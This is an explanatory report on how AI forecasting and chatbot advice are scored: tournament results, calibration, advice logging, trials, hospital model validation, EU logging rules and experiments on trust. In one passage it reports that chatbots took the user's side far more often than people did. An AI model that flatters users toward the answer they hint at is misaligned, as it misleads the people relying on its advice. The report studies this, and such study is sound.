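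The claim that none was demonstrably better corrects for the number of entries Dominus tested, since a few among hundreds of forecasters will seem to beat the market by luck. Without the correction, Cassi AI's system (p = 0.004) and the superforecasters (p = 0.017) both pass the test. Dominus thinks it is fair to judge these two without it, because other people had already singled them out. That is reasonable for the superforecasters, who have been the benchmark's standard since 2024, but less convincing for Cassi AI's system, which the institute singled out because it had ranked first, largely on the same data.

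All this is consistent with AI systems and superforecasters performing equally well. The institute compared AI systems with superforecasters, while Dominus compared each of them with the market. The superforecasters also had the prices, and one wrote, "I think the current market price of 36% is about right." Two forecasters who start from the same good price and make small, sensible changes will get about the same score, slightly better than the price's. The test also doesn't show that the two are merely copying the price, since both are estimated to beat the market by a useful amount.

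Most personal questions have no market price. Someone who wants to know whether the central bank will cut interest rates can look one up, and would do better with it than with most ForecastBench entries, but nobody runs a market on whether that person's employer will cut jobs in March. A score that a system earned when it could see the market price is therefore a poor guide to how well it would answer the question about jobs.

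A *Financial Times* test on US interest-rate decisions, described by Good Judgment, illustrates this dependence. An AI system did as well as the market but, according to its own explanations, relied heavily on market trackers. Before the September 2025 meeting, superforecasters put the chance of a cut at 100%, while the market was in the low 90s. The cut happened, but a forecast of 100% instead of 92% improves the Brier score for that question by only 0.006. Good Judgment says superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on these decisions, and a consistent record would be better evidence than one meeting.

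Comparing scores published in different months can also mislead. In April 2026 Good Judgment reported that superforecasters led the nearest AI on market questions by 80.3 to 75.8. By August the superforecasters' score had fallen to 75.6, although their forecasts and their advantage over the market hadn't changed. The score fell because it includes the average difficulty of all the market questions, which had risen. Anyone who compared an AI's August score with the superforecasters' April score would have underrated the AI.

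### Passing a calibration test without knowing anything

Some developers advertise that their system is well calibrated, but a forecaster can be well calibrated without knowing anything about the events. Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved in 1998 that a forecaster who chooses predictions partly at random can become calibrated in the long run on any sequence of events. This holds even if an opponent who knows the method picks the events to spoil the record, as long as the opponent picks each event before seeing the forecaster's random choice.

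Foster later published a simpler version of the method, in which the forecaster tallies how often events happened after each forecast. The forecasts might be limited to 0%, 10%, 20% and so on up to 100%.

1. If some number has matched its record to within 5 points so far, or hasn't been used yet, the forecaster says that number.
2. Otherwise every number has been either too low or too high. The forecaster can't have been too low at 100% or too high at 0%, so somewhere on the scale there are two neighbors, say 30% and 40%, where 30% has been too low and 40% too high.
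3. The forecaster picks one of those two at random. If the event happens, saying 40% improves the record for 40%, while saying 30% makes the record for 30% worse. If the event doesn't happen, the effects are reversed. With the right odds, the expected improvement and damage roughly cancel whatever the opponent does.

The total error therefore grows more slowly than the number of forecasts, so the average error shrinks until every number the forecaster uses frequently is right to within about 5 points. The forecaster never needs to know what the events are.

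The method produces calibration but not discrimination, the ability to tell which events will happen. A forecaster with equal calibration and better discrimination would beat the markets, although Tabarrok writes of their calibration, "Can't beat that".

Faking skill is much harder when two forecasters are compared on the same events. Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein showed in 2008 that if one of the two knows the true probabilities, comparing their forecasts with what happened will eventually identify that forecaster, unless the other's forecasts are nearly the same. The head-to-head score on Metaculus is this kind of comparison. An ignorant forecaster could still tie by copying a rival, so it matters that the bots can't see the professionals' forecasts. A win is also little evidence of skill if the rival is weak.

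Bot makers recalibrate forecasts using past results. If events that a bot called 90% likely have happened 80% of the time, they change its future 90% forecasts to 80%. Metaculus found that a version of this improved bots' Brier scores by 0.016 on yes-or-no questions. Users can take the adjusted probabilities at face value, but the bot is no better at identifying which of two events is more likely, because the adjustment doesn't change the order of its forecasts.

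### Conditional questions

People who ask for advice usually want to know what will happen *if* they do something. A good score on ordinary questions may not carry over to these conditional questions. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions about a year earlier and found that they did significantly worse. Experts told Alexander that the systems were probably still worse than top superforecasters at this, and expected them to improve gradually. The institute is preparing a better test.

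Karger and colleagues found something similar in 2024, when they asked models for the probability that two events would both happen. This is closely related to forecasting B if A happens, because that probability is the chance of both divided by the chance of A. The best model had a Brier score of 0.130. Multiplying the superforecasters' separate forecasts, which ignores any connection between the events, would have scored 0.076. Models have improved greatly since then, so the size of that gap is out of date.

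Even a perfect conditional forecast can lead to bad advice. Suppose a shop tends to cut prices when demand is weak, and demand is weak half the time.

| Demand | Chance that the shop cuts prices | Chance that sales fall if it does | Chance that sales fall if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 80% | 50% | 70% |
| Strong | 20% | 10% | 20% |

Cutting prices makes a fall in sales less likely whether demand is weak or strong. But most price cuts happen when demand is weak, so sales fall after 42% of cuts and only 30% of the time when prices aren't cut. A forecaster who gave those two numbers would be perfectly calibrated, but an owner who took them as advice would keep prices high. Keeping prices high instead of cutting them raises the overall chance of a fall in sales from 30% to 45%.

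The owner needs a causal forecast, but we can't tell from outcomes alone whether one was right, because we never see what would have happened otherwise. According to Alexander, researchers at the institute are getting around this with *Freeciv*, a strategy game in which they can reload a saved game, change one decision and play on many times. They can then compare the AI's causal forecasts with what the change did, at least in the game.

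### Forecasting AI progress

A good record in one field may not carry over to another, such as forecasting AI itself. Alexander writes that top human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. One example Alexander cites is their summer 2026 forecast that AI had only a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, a famous set of math problems, before the end of the year.

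A single surprise is weak evidence, since one in twenty events with a true probability of 5% should happen. The repeated errors in the same direction are stronger evidence, but not as strong as the same number of unrelated errors would be. Forecasts about mathematics, coding and other AI abilities all depend on how fast the underlying models improve, so someone who misjudges that speed will get many of them wrong together. Alexander adds that some experts see no problem with these forecasts.

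Projections of progress in AI forecasting were also too slow. In October 2025, Bastani and colleagues extended the trend in ForecastBench scores and estimated that AI would match superforecasters in November 2026. Kučinskas and colleagues updated the projection in spring 2026 to May 2027, with a 95% interval starting in April 2026. The institute reported likely parity in July 2026, which was within the interval but close to its early end.

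Superforecasters earned their reputation mainly on geopolitical questions, and for many of those it helps to assume that things will change slowly. Metaculus likewise tells its own bots that good forecasters put extra weight on the status quo. That habit may make forecasts less accurate in a field that changes unusually fast, although nobody has shown that it explains the errors. Someone who relies on a forecaster's record should therefore check that it includes questions similar to their own.

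The contests leave out much of what people ask about. ForecastBench has only yes-or-no questions, and those that have resolved so far are mostly short-range. The questions in Metaculus's spring tournament all resolved within about five months. Neither result is much evidence of how well an AI can forecast house prices ten years ahead.

### The tournament system and the chatbot

The systems at the top of these contests differ from the chatbots most people use. Cassi AI's system breaks a question into smaller ones and searches for recent information on them. It filters what it finds, collects forecasts from several models, and has another model weigh their reasoning and give a final probability. In a fall 2025 tournament, according to Metaculus, winning bots made about 28 calls to a language model per question, compared with 7 for the others.

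Developers call this extra machinery scaffolding, and Metaculus estimates that good scaffolding was worth about nine months of progress in the underlying models. Alexander estimates that ordinary models are about six months behind specialized systems, and expected ordinary models to match top human forecasters by the end of 2026.

Metaculus also enters simple bots that all use the same prompt. One of them won the tournament in early 2025, but in spring 2026 the best came 18th of 173, according to Metaculus. Even these simple bots search the news, make five separate forecasts and combine them, which is more than a chatbot normally does when asked a quick question.

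Scores also differ between AI systems. Wilson reports that in summer 2026 the team of the ten best bots almost tied with the professionals, but a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08. That score is equivalent to giving about 53% to what happened when the professionals gave it 60%. A user who heard that "AI matches the professionals" and picked a bot at random would probably overrate it.

Tournament bots also get better questions, each with background information, a deadline and a rule for deciding the answer. Metaculus prompts its own bots to consider how much time is left, what will happen if nothing changes, and how the event could happen or not. A user could ask a chatbot to do the same. But many users describe their situation in their own words, often with a hint of the answer they want, and the chatbots in Cheng and colleagues' experiments took the user's side far more often than people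 did.

Scores on ForecastBench and Metaculus don't measure how well an AI turns a vague question into one with a definite answer, because the organizers settle what each question means before any AI sees it. When a user asks whether this is a good time to buy a house, somebody has to decide what to forecast, such as prices in the area next year, mortgage rates, or the user's job prospects. In trials by Good Judgment, AI systems often wrote forecasting questions badly, leaving the rules ambiguous or assuming that data existed when it didn't.

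## How could the advice people actually receive be logged and scored?

Advice in a private chat, unlike a forecasting tournament question, has to be put into a form that can be scored, and research on it often stops when the chat ends. *When AI Gives Advice* (2025), for example, found that chatbots can give better advice on well-being than online communities, but each study was a single session, so it couldn't show what happened to people who took the advice.

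Scoring *deployed advice*, the advice an AI gives to real users, takes six steps. Somebody has to record the advice, extract a checkable claim, set a probability and a deadline, have an outsider judge whether the claim proved true, compare the forecast with a baseline, and publish every result.

### One piece of advice, from chat to score

Suppose a bookkeeper asks a chatbot whether to take a six-month course in data analysis. The chatbot says the course would be well worth it and that an analyst job is "very achievable" afterward. The table shows how the six steps would apply to this advice.

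| Step | What goes in the log | What it corrects |
|---|---|---|
| Record the advice | The exact text, the date (March 1, 2027) and the model version | Hindsight, because nobody has to remember what the chatbot said |
| Extract a claim | "If the bookkeeper finishes the course, an employer will offer them a data-analyst job in writing" | Vagueness |
| Fix a probability and a deadline | 70%, by February 29, 2028; void if the bookkeeper hasn't finished the course by August 31, 2027 | Vagueness and selective recall |
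| Have an outsider resolve it | The grader sees an offer letter dated January 20, 2028, and marks the claim true | Selective recall, and reinterpretation after the event |
| Compare with a baseline | 55%, the share of earlier graduates who got such an offer in time, which went into the log in March 2027 | Hindsight, because success can't come to seem obvious |
| Publish everything | The result joins every other prediction by that model version and stays public after the company retires it | Survivorship |

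The chatbot's Brier penalty for this prediction is 0.09, compared with 0.20 for the baseline. If no offer had come, the penalties would have been 0.49 and 0.30.

Hindsight appears twice in the table because a record of the forecast's exact text corrects only false memories of what it said. To correct the feeling that anyone could have predicted the outcome, someone has to write down a baseline in advance. A grader who looks up the course's success rate only after the offer arrives could choose a figure that makes the chatbot look good or bad.

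The deadline corrects selective recall only if the logging program prompts the bookkeeper for the outcome on February 29, even if nothing has happened. People overlook non-events such as a job offer that never came.

### Getting claims out of advice

Vagueness is the hardest of the four errors to remove, because much advice can't be checked until somebody rewrites it. AI can do some of the rewriting. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write 14,073 forecasting questions, starting from news articles and the written reasoning behind revenue forecasts for large companies. Other agents rejected any question that looked ambiguous, trivial or hard to resolve, and a program removed duplicates, leaving about 11% of the questions. From a hand-checked sample of 100, the researchers estimate that 4% of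 the remaining questions were unanswerable, compared with about 8% of questions on Metaculus.

Their system could discard nine questions in ten because its questions could be about anything. An advice log that did the same would score only the chatbot's clearest advice, just as the audits of stock-market gurus covered only the gurus' clearer forecasts. Whoever runs the log should therefore also publish the share of advice that couldn't be scored.

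That share can be large. World Monitor, a site that publishes AI forecasts of political and economic events, keeps a public scorecard. Its founder reported in July that 92 of the 124 forecasts it had closed were void because their criteria proved too vague to judge (Habib, 2026, *We Grade Our Own Forecasts*). Most of the void forecasts were about infrastructure.

*Design Sketches* (2025), from the research group Forethought, proposes a browser tool for "reliability tracking". It would collect a public figure's past statements, have a language model check the factual claims, predictions and promises among them, and show a rating for each topic. For a vague claim, it would take a weighted average across the plausible interpretations.

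Suppose "a serious possibility" is equally likely to mean 20% or 80%. If the tool averages the two probabilities, it will score the claim as a 50% forecast, with a Brier penalty of 0.25. If it scores each interpretation separately and averages the penalties, the result is 0.34, whether or not the event happens. The second method is better for this purpose because it penalizes a pundit for saying "a serious possibility" instead of "50%", while the first scores both the same.

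Advice from a chatbot is easier to log and score than advice from a pundit, because the logging program can prompt the chatbot for a probability as soon as it has given the advice. The program should also show the user that probability. Otherwise, if the chatbot called a goal "very achievable" and then gave it a 70% chance, the program would score the 70% while the user relied on "very achievable", which they may have understood as 90%.

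Forethought estimates that assessing one person's record would cost between a few cents and a few hundred dollars, depending on how many claims the tool checks and how thoroughly. It expects people to cause more trouble than the technology. People with poor records would have a reason to discredit the ratings, and some might sue. Others might delete old statements or say only safe, boring things, so Forethought suggests also tracking who deletes statements and who makes interesting claims.

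### Resolving the claims

AI can also resolve many claims about public events. Bosse and colleagues used three copies of an AI agent to resolve questions, with a fourth agent to break ties. A human expert checked 100 of the results and found four mistakes, for an estimated error rate of about 5%. Two were wrong answers, and in the other two the agents should have declared the question void. The agents tended to accept search snippets without checking whether the rules allowed the source. The expert took 13 minutes per question on average, even with AI help.

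A software developer tried something similar on the *All-In Podcast*, a show about business and technology, by having AI extract and grade the hosts' predictions. Two models from different companies agreed on 89% of the right-or-wrong grades. One of them must be wrong whenever they disagree, so their average error rate was at least 5.5%, and it was higher if they also made some of the same mistakes.

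Random errors of this size do little harm. With a 5% error rate, an advisor who is right 60% of the time appears to be right 59% of the time. Errors that favor the advisor would be worse, so someone other than the advisor should decide whether each prediction came true.

An audit in October 2026 found errors in how World Monitor had graded its own forecasts. The scorer had recorded some outcomes without reading the data that decided them and counted some forecasts more than once. It had also graded some at a later probability than the one first published, which defeats the purpose of recording a forecast at the start. The published rules were sensible, but the software didn't always follow them. Habib added a notice to the July article saying that its figures were unreliable.

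The withdrawn figures also show how much the baseline matters. World Monitor had reported a Brier score of 0.202 on 32 forecasts and pointed out that saying "50%" every time would score 0.25. But its table implies that only five of the 32 events happened. According to Bosse and colleagues, about 30% of yes-or-no questions on Metaculus resolve as yes, and saying "30%" every time would have scored 0.15 on World Monitor's events. So even if the figures had been right, the forecasts would have scored worse than guessing 30% every time.

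Logging private outcomes, such as a job offer, depends on the user. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a browser extension called BITE that asks people to rate a chatbot's answer right after the chat. It asks for a second rating when it detects a later event that seems related, such as a booking confirmation after a conversation about travel. Eight people used BITE for two weeks, and 71 of their 182 recorded conversations received a second rating. When people changed their rating of how much they trusted an answer, they mostly lowered it.

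With eight users, the study tests the tool more than it shows anything about trust. The change in trust had a p-value of 0.045, which is weak evidence given that trust was one of six qualities people rated.

BITE also differs from a scoring log in two ways. First, it collects a new opinion, so hindsight bias and outcome bias can affect the second rating if the user knows how things turned out. Second, it prompts the user only after it detects an event. If the bookkeeper never gets an offer, there may be no email to trigger the prompt, so the software could overlook failed predictions much as people do. Prompting at a fixed deadline avoids this problem.

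### How many predictions it takes

Suppose an advisor answers yes-or-no questions, and we want to know whether they are right 60% of the time or are only guessing. The usual standard is a test with 5% significance and 80% power. At 5% significance, a guesser has a 5% chance of a result so far from 50%, in either direction, that we wrongly rule out guessing. With 80% power, an advisor who really is right 60% of the time has an 80% chance of passing. The number of predictions needed is:

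n = [(1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(0.6 × 0.4)) / (0.6 − 0.5)]² ≈ 194

The figures 1.96 and 0.84 come from the bell curve and correspond to 5% significance and 80% power. To pass, the advisor has to get about 111 of the 194 right.

| Advisor's true accuracy | Predictions needed to tell it from 50% |
|---|---|
| 55% | 783 |
| 60% | 194 |
| 70% | 47 |

Comparing two chatbots takes more claims than testing one, because luck affects both scores. If they answer different questions, and one is right 60% of the time and the other 50%, each needs about 388 claims. Mistakes in resolving the claims also raise the number needed. With a 5% error rate, the 194 claims for one chatbot become about 240.

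A user who gets one checkable prediction a month would need about 16 years to collect 194, and the provider would have replaced the model many times by then. A provider with millions of users could collect that many in a day. Checking the 194 outcomes by hand at 13 minutes each would take about 42 hours, which is little work for a company but not for a user.

The calculation assumes that the predictions are independent, but a provider's predictions often aren't. If thousands of bookkeepers ask about data-analysis jobs in the same year, a hiring slump will make most of the optimistic forecasts wrong at once. Statisticians allow for this by multiplying the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of related predictions in each group and r is the correlation within a group. With groups of ten and a correlation of 0.2, the required sample rises from 194 to about 540. The provider also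 needs a large enough sample for each subject, since a good score on travel plans is weak evidence of good career advice.

### The path not taken

The offer letter shows that the chatbot's forecast came true, but not that its advice was good. The bookkeeper might have found an equally good job without the course and saved the fees. Nobody can check, because the bookkeeper can't both take the course and skip it.

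A chatbot could even get an excellent score while giving harmful advice. Suppose 100 people each have a 40% chance of promotion if they apply. A chatbot tells each person that their chance of being promoted this year is 5%, so nobody applies and nobody is promoted. The chatbot's Brier score is 0.0025, which is almost perfect, but about 40 people would have been promoted if they had all applied. Rewording the forecast as "5% if you apply" doesn't help, because nobody applies and so none of the 100 predictions can be scored.

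Randomized trials get around this by comparing groups. If chance decides who receives the advice, the people who don't receive it show roughly what would have happened to the others without it.

*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial of this kind, which the UK AI Security Institute ran with 2,302 people. Most of them spent 20 minutes discussing their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o, a now outdated model, while a randomly chosen comparison group talked to it about hobbies and interests. Two to three weeks later, about 75% of the people who had discussed a personal problem said they had followed the chatbot's advice, as did 59.5% of the hobby group. Even when the advice had high stakes, more than 60% said they had followed it.

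Right after the conversation, people who had received advice on a problem felt slightly worse than those who had discussed hobbies. By the follow-up, there was no detectable difference in well-being between the two groups.

Without a comparison group, a log would have pointed to the opposite conclusion, that the advice worked. Among people who had discussed a problem, those who followed the advice improved more than those who didn't, by 0.11 points on the study's combined well-being scale. But the gap was larger, at 0.17 points, in the hobby group, where the advice had nothing to do with anyone's problems. Luettgau and colleagues suggest that people who were ready to make changes may have been more likely both to follow advice and to feel better. Some participants may also have reported both because they thought the researchers expected them to.

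The trial doesn't show that the advice was useless. The chatbot also advised the hobby group, and most of them said they followed the advice, so the trial didn't compare getting advice with getting none. Three weeks is too soon to judge a career change. The researchers measured how people felt, not whether the chatbot's predictions came true, so we can't tell from the result how accurate the chatbot was.

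The comparison group matters as much in such a trial as the baseline does in a forecasting contest. *When LLMs Can't Help* (2025) tested the effect of adding two language-model features to a simple rule-based chatbot that reads people's food diaries. One feature varied the chatbot's wording, and the other offered counseling. They had little or no effect on people's diets, emotional well-being or engagement. Without the simpler chatbot for comparison, people might have credited the language model with whatever the food diary achieved.

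A trial of the bookkeeper's advice would need about 388 people in each group to detect a rise from 50% to 60% in the share who get a job offer. If a quarter of the people given the advice didn't follow it and gained nothing, the average rise would shrink to 7.5 points and each group would need about 690 people. A trial of that size is feasible for one common piece of advice, but nobody could run a separate trial for everything a chatbot recommends.

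### Scoring advice against a model

A simulation can show how the same person would fare under different decisions. MIT Sloan's *Half of Americans now ask AI for financial advice* (2026) describes how Taha Choukhmane of MIT and colleagues used one to score financial advice. They asked 1,000 people to write prompts describing their situation and asking how much to save and how to invest. The researchers then simulated people's lives from age 22 to 90, including job changes, taxes and random shocks. At each stage, they sent a chatbot prompts from real people in similar situations and had the simulated person follow its advice. They judged the resulting decisions against a standard economic model of lifetime saving.

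The chatbots did better than the researchers had expected. Simulated people who followed their advice came closer to what the economic model recommends than real people do. They saved more while working, diversified, and held fewer shares as they aged. The advice was weaker after a shock. For example, Vereckey's *AI financial advice is surprisingly good* reports that the chatbots told people who had lost a job to cut spending too sharply, even if they had savings.

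The simulation also showed differences that no single user could notice. When the chatbot answered prompts from people with little financial knowledge, its advice left the simulated person with nearly $50,000 (about 4%) less at age 60 than when it answered prompts from more knowledgeable people, even though income and investment returns were the same. A log of the chatbot's answers without the users' questions would not show this gap.

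The British trial by Luettgau and colleagues followed real people but had no standard for what good advice would have been. The MIT study by Choukhmane's team had one, but it simulated people who did everything the chatbot said and measured no real outcomes, so its scores are only as good as its economic model. A person who retires with less money isn't necessarily worse off if they enjoyed spending it or avoided risks that would have worried them. Choukhmane told Vereckey that financial advice from AI has no clear benchmarks yet.

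Career advice has no agreed theory to serve as a benchmark. For the bookkeeper, the most practical course is probably to score the forecasts in every chat and run trials on the few recommendations the chatbot gives most often.

### What happened when hospitals checked

Of the groups discussed here, hospitals have the most experience scoring AI predictions in everyday use. In 2018 Epic Systems, a large American maker of medical-records software, released a model that warned doctors when a patient might be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. According to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, Epic developed and validated the model on 405,000 patient encounters.

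In 2021, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* independently tested Epic's model on 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan and found an AUC of 0.63, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83.

Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026) later combined the results of outside tests of several Epic models in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*.

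| What the model predicts | AUC that Epic reported | AUC in outside tests |
|---|---|---|
| Sepsis (first version) | 0.76–0.83 | 0.65 |
| A patient's condition getting worse | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Unplanned readmission | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Need for end-of-life care | 0.89 | 0.76 |
| Missed appointments | 0.77 | 0.62 |

Epic's figure was higher in every row, though only slightly for two of the models. Epic may still have graded fairly, because it had tested the models at a few hospitals, and a model often does worse on patients unlike those its developers used. In one of the studies, the first sepsis model's AUC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72 across nine hospitals, so even an accurate average could have misled some of the model's users.

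Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems. The old version kept running silently, so the researchers could compare the two on the same patients. The new version did better at all four systems, with AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. Scoring the old version was useful because more than 100 organizations were still using it in August 2025.

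Even the new version's alerts were mostly false alarms, because sepsis is rare. When the researchers set the threshold to catch 60% of cases, only 13% to 26% of flagged patients went on to develop sepsis. The score also depends on what counts as one prediction. The model updates its estimate every 15 minutes, and half of the patients in Michigan had 93 or more estimates. The AUC there was 0.82 when each hospital stay counted once. It fell to 0.75 when every estimate counted separately and sepsis had to begin within four hours, and only about 2% of those alerts were correct. Anyone scoring a chatbot would also have to decide whether to count ten answers to the same user's repeated question as one prediction or ten.

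Scoring advice is also hard because no one sees what would have happened without it. If an alert leads a doctor to treat an infection before it becomes sepsis, the patient never meets the definition of sepsis, so the scorer counts a successful alert as a false alarm.

*Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) describes a government survey of American hospitals. Of those that used predictive AI in 2024, 82% said they had tested at least some of their models for accuracy, and 71% said they had tested most or all of them, up from 63% in 2023. In addition, 79% said they monitored at least some models after putting them into use.

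Chang and colleagues report that 80% of hospitals tested their models for accuracy in 2023, while a University of Minnesota summary of that year's survey puts the figure at 61%, probably because it counts only hospitals that tested most or all of their models. Both figures are self-reported, and about half of the hospitals invited to take the 2024 survey didn't respond. Hospitals also don't have to publish their test results, so a hospital considering buying a model may never learn that it scored poorly elsewhere.

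### What the law makes companies record

European law will soon require some AI systems to keep logs, but nobody could use those logs to score advice. The EU AI Act's *Article 12* requires "high-risk" systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, to help people identify risks and monitor how the systems operate. Providers must keep these logs for at least six months, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, and the European Commission's *Article 26* sets the same minimum for organizations that use the systems. Data-protection law can override both minimums.

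The rules were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed them in July. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026) gives the new dates as December 2, 2027, for stand-alone systems in areas such as employment, education and credit, and August 2, 2028, for AI in products such as medical devices. High-risk systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

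An employer's program for screening applicants would probably count as high-risk, but a general chatbot that tells the bookkeeper to take a course probably wouldn't. Even for high-risk systems, the Act mostly leaves open what to record, as appliedAI Institute's *Record-keeping* points out. Article 12 lists the minimum information to log only for certain biometric systems, and it doesn't require anyone to record whether a prediction came true or to publish a score. Keeping logs for six months would also be too short for the bookkeeper's forecast, which takes a year to resolve.

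### The cost to privacy

A longer and fuller log would contain more private information. Someone asking for career advice may mention an illness or a dispute with a manager. Scoring the advice also requires learning what happened months later, which means keeping a way to contact the person and evidence such as an offer letter or a test result.

BITE reduces the risk by keeping browsing data on the user's computer. When it detects a relevant event, it asks the user to share their browsing history from between the chat and the event, and uploads nothing if they refuse. A scoring log could go further and delete the conversation after extracting the claim, keeping only the forecast, the deadline, the model version and the outcome. But then no outsider could check whether the extracted claim fairly represented what the chatbot said. As a compromise, the log could keep full conversations only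 for a random sample of users who agree to it.

Asking for consent protects users but can reintroduce survivorship bias. Suppose 60% of a chatbot's predictions are right, and half the users who received a right prediction report the outcome, but only a quarter of those who received a wrong one do. The log will show 75% accuracy. Publishing the response rate would at least warn readers, and the scorer could try much harder to reach a small random sample of the people who didn't reply. Persistence can work, at least with volunteers from a research panel, since about 95% of the participants in the British trial came back for the follow-up.

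## Does a published record change whom people trust, and how do advisors respond?

A scored log can correct people's trust only if they look at the score and give it the right weight. Most experiments on this predate chatbots and used simple statistical models that made one kind of prediction. Advisors may also change what they say, and whom they advise, once they know someone is scoring them.

### A stated score against twenty results

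In *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019) gave 1,994 people 40 rounds of the speed-dating task that Lu and Yin later used. In each round, people made a prediction, saw a model's prediction and could then change their own. Some had read beforehand that the model was right 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% of the time on a large set of earlier cases, while others were given no figure. Everyone saw the same model predictions. Halfway through, a screen showed participants their own accuracy so far and the model's, which was 80% for everyone.

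Before seeing that screen, people switched to the model's answer more often if they had read that the model was 90% or 95% accurate. The stated accuracy explained about 6% of the variation in how often people switched before the screen, and only 1.4% afterward. Paying people for correct predictions made no detectable difference.

Twenty results are weak evidence of a model's accuracy. A model that is right 90% of the time will get 16 or fewer out of 20 right about 13% of the time. Someone who had read "90%" and then saw 80% therefore had little reason to change their mind, unless they suspected that the new cases were harder. That suspicion can be justified, as the hospitals that bought Epic's first sepsis model discovered. But a chatbot user who sees a few bad forecasts might disregard a published record of thousands just because they saw the bad ones themselves.

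In a second experiment, with 757 people, the model's stated accuracy was 60% or 90%, and it got either 55% or 100% of the first 20 cases right. After a perfect run, people still followed the "90%" model more than the "60%" one. After a run of 55%, there was no clear difference. In a third experiment, 1,042 people all saw the same predictions in the second half. They followed these more if the model had done well in the first half, whatever its stated accuracy. They also followed the model more if its stated accuracy was 90% rather than 50%, even after a poor run.

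People seemed to compare the model's accuracy with their own. Their trust tended to rise if the model had beaten them, except when it had done much worse than its stated accuracy. A company that exaggerates its AI's accuracy may therefore lose users' trust even if the AI is more accurate than the users.

### Knowing one's own score

People deciding whether to follow an AI that is right 75% of the time also need to know how often they would be right without it. In *How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy*, He, Buijsman and Gadiraju (2023) asked 281 people to approve or reject ten loan applications. One group saw only the AI's advice. A second also read that the AI was 75% accurate. A third read that figure and an analogy comparing the AI's reliability with that of a weather forecast, a vaccine or French trains.

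Neither the figure nor the analogies changed how much people relied on the AI. On average, they got 52% of the decisions right. They would have got 70% right by accepting all the AI's advice. The group with the analogies did worst, at 48%. A second study, in which 248 people each saw analogies from several subjects, didn't find better reliance either.

People who knew the subject of their analogy well did feel that they understood the system better, so He and colleagues conclude that poor understanding of the figure isn't the problem. They suspect that people overestimated their own skill. This is plausible, but the study didn't objectively test whether anyone understood the figure. The results also don't show a simple reluctance to use AI, because about half of people's mistakes came from agreeing with the AI when it was wrong.

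Someone who is right half the time and has no special knowledge of a case should follow a 70%-accurate AI whenever they disagree on a yes-or-no question, since the AI will be right in 70% of those disagreements. The participants switched to the AI's answer in only about 40% of them. So even people who know an AI's accuracy exactly can rely on it too little if they treat "70% accurate" as a reason to follow it only some of the time.

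Liang, Sloane and colleagues (2022) got better results in *Adapting to the algorithm* by giving people information about their own performance. In three experiments, people made judgments about images, such as which way a cloud of dots was moving, with help from an algorithm they knew was 70% accurate. After training, people typically got about 95% of the easier images right without help, but only about 52% of the harder ones. They mostly ignored the algorithm on the easier images and relied on it for the harder ones.

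The best strategy was to follow the algorithm only on the hard images. With equal numbers of easy and hard images, someone who did this would get about 83% right, compared with about 74% for a typical person working alone and 70% for someone who always followed the algorithm.

But Liang's participants had a big advantage over people who ask for forecasts. They could practice the same task many times and see whether an image was hard. Most people have never scored their own predictions about careers or house prices, so they can't compare their accuracy with the AI's.

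Feedback can also encourage people to try to outperform an aid they should follow. Liang and colleagues describe a 1986 study in which people guessed which students had graduated with honors, using a rule that was 70% accurate. Some participants read that people who try to beat the rule usually do much worse. Most tried anyway, and more of them tried when they received feedback.

### More detailed scores

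*Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a score helps more if it applies to the case at hand. The 272 participants predicted whether people earned more than $80,000 a year and learned the answer each time. The AI advising them was right in 80% of cases.

| What participants saw | Average share correct |
|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% |
| The AI's prediction | 79.0% |
| The prediction and its overall accuracy (80%) | 79.6% |
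| The prediction and the AI's confidence in it | 82.5% |
| The prediction and the AI's accuracy on similar cases | 81.5% |

Only the last two groups did significantly better than people without an AI. The overall figure made people follow the AI more often but didn't clearly improve their results, presumably because people couldn't tell from it which predictions to doubt.

The more detailed figures also did some harm. The researchers had chosen the AI's eight mistakes so that it was overconfident in four of them. Participants who saw its confidence, or its accuracy on similar cases, were more likely to follow its advice in those four cases and less likely to in the other four. Showing users a chatbot's score by subject should therefore help if the score is right for the question they are asking, but may leave them worse off than no score if it isn't.

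### When people see an algorithm make mistakes

Even an excellent record contains mistakes, and people may forgive a machine's mistakes less readily than a person's. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) reported five studies with 2,367 people. Participants predicted how MBA students would rank among their classmates, using application data, in three studies, and how US states ranked for air travel in the other two. In every study, a statistical model made the same predictions more accurately than people did.

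In four of the studies, participants first saw practice results from the model, from a human forecaster, from both or from neither. The human forecaster was either the participant or someone who had taken part earlier. Participants then chose whether to tie their bonus to the model's forecasts or the human's.

In all four studies, people who had seen the model's results chose it less often than people who hadn't. Seeing the human's mistakes didn't make people significantly less likely to choose the human. Most people who saw both perform saw the model beat the human, and even those who did chose the model less often than people who hadn't seen it perform. That last difference was statistically significant in three of the four studies (p = 0.11 in the other).

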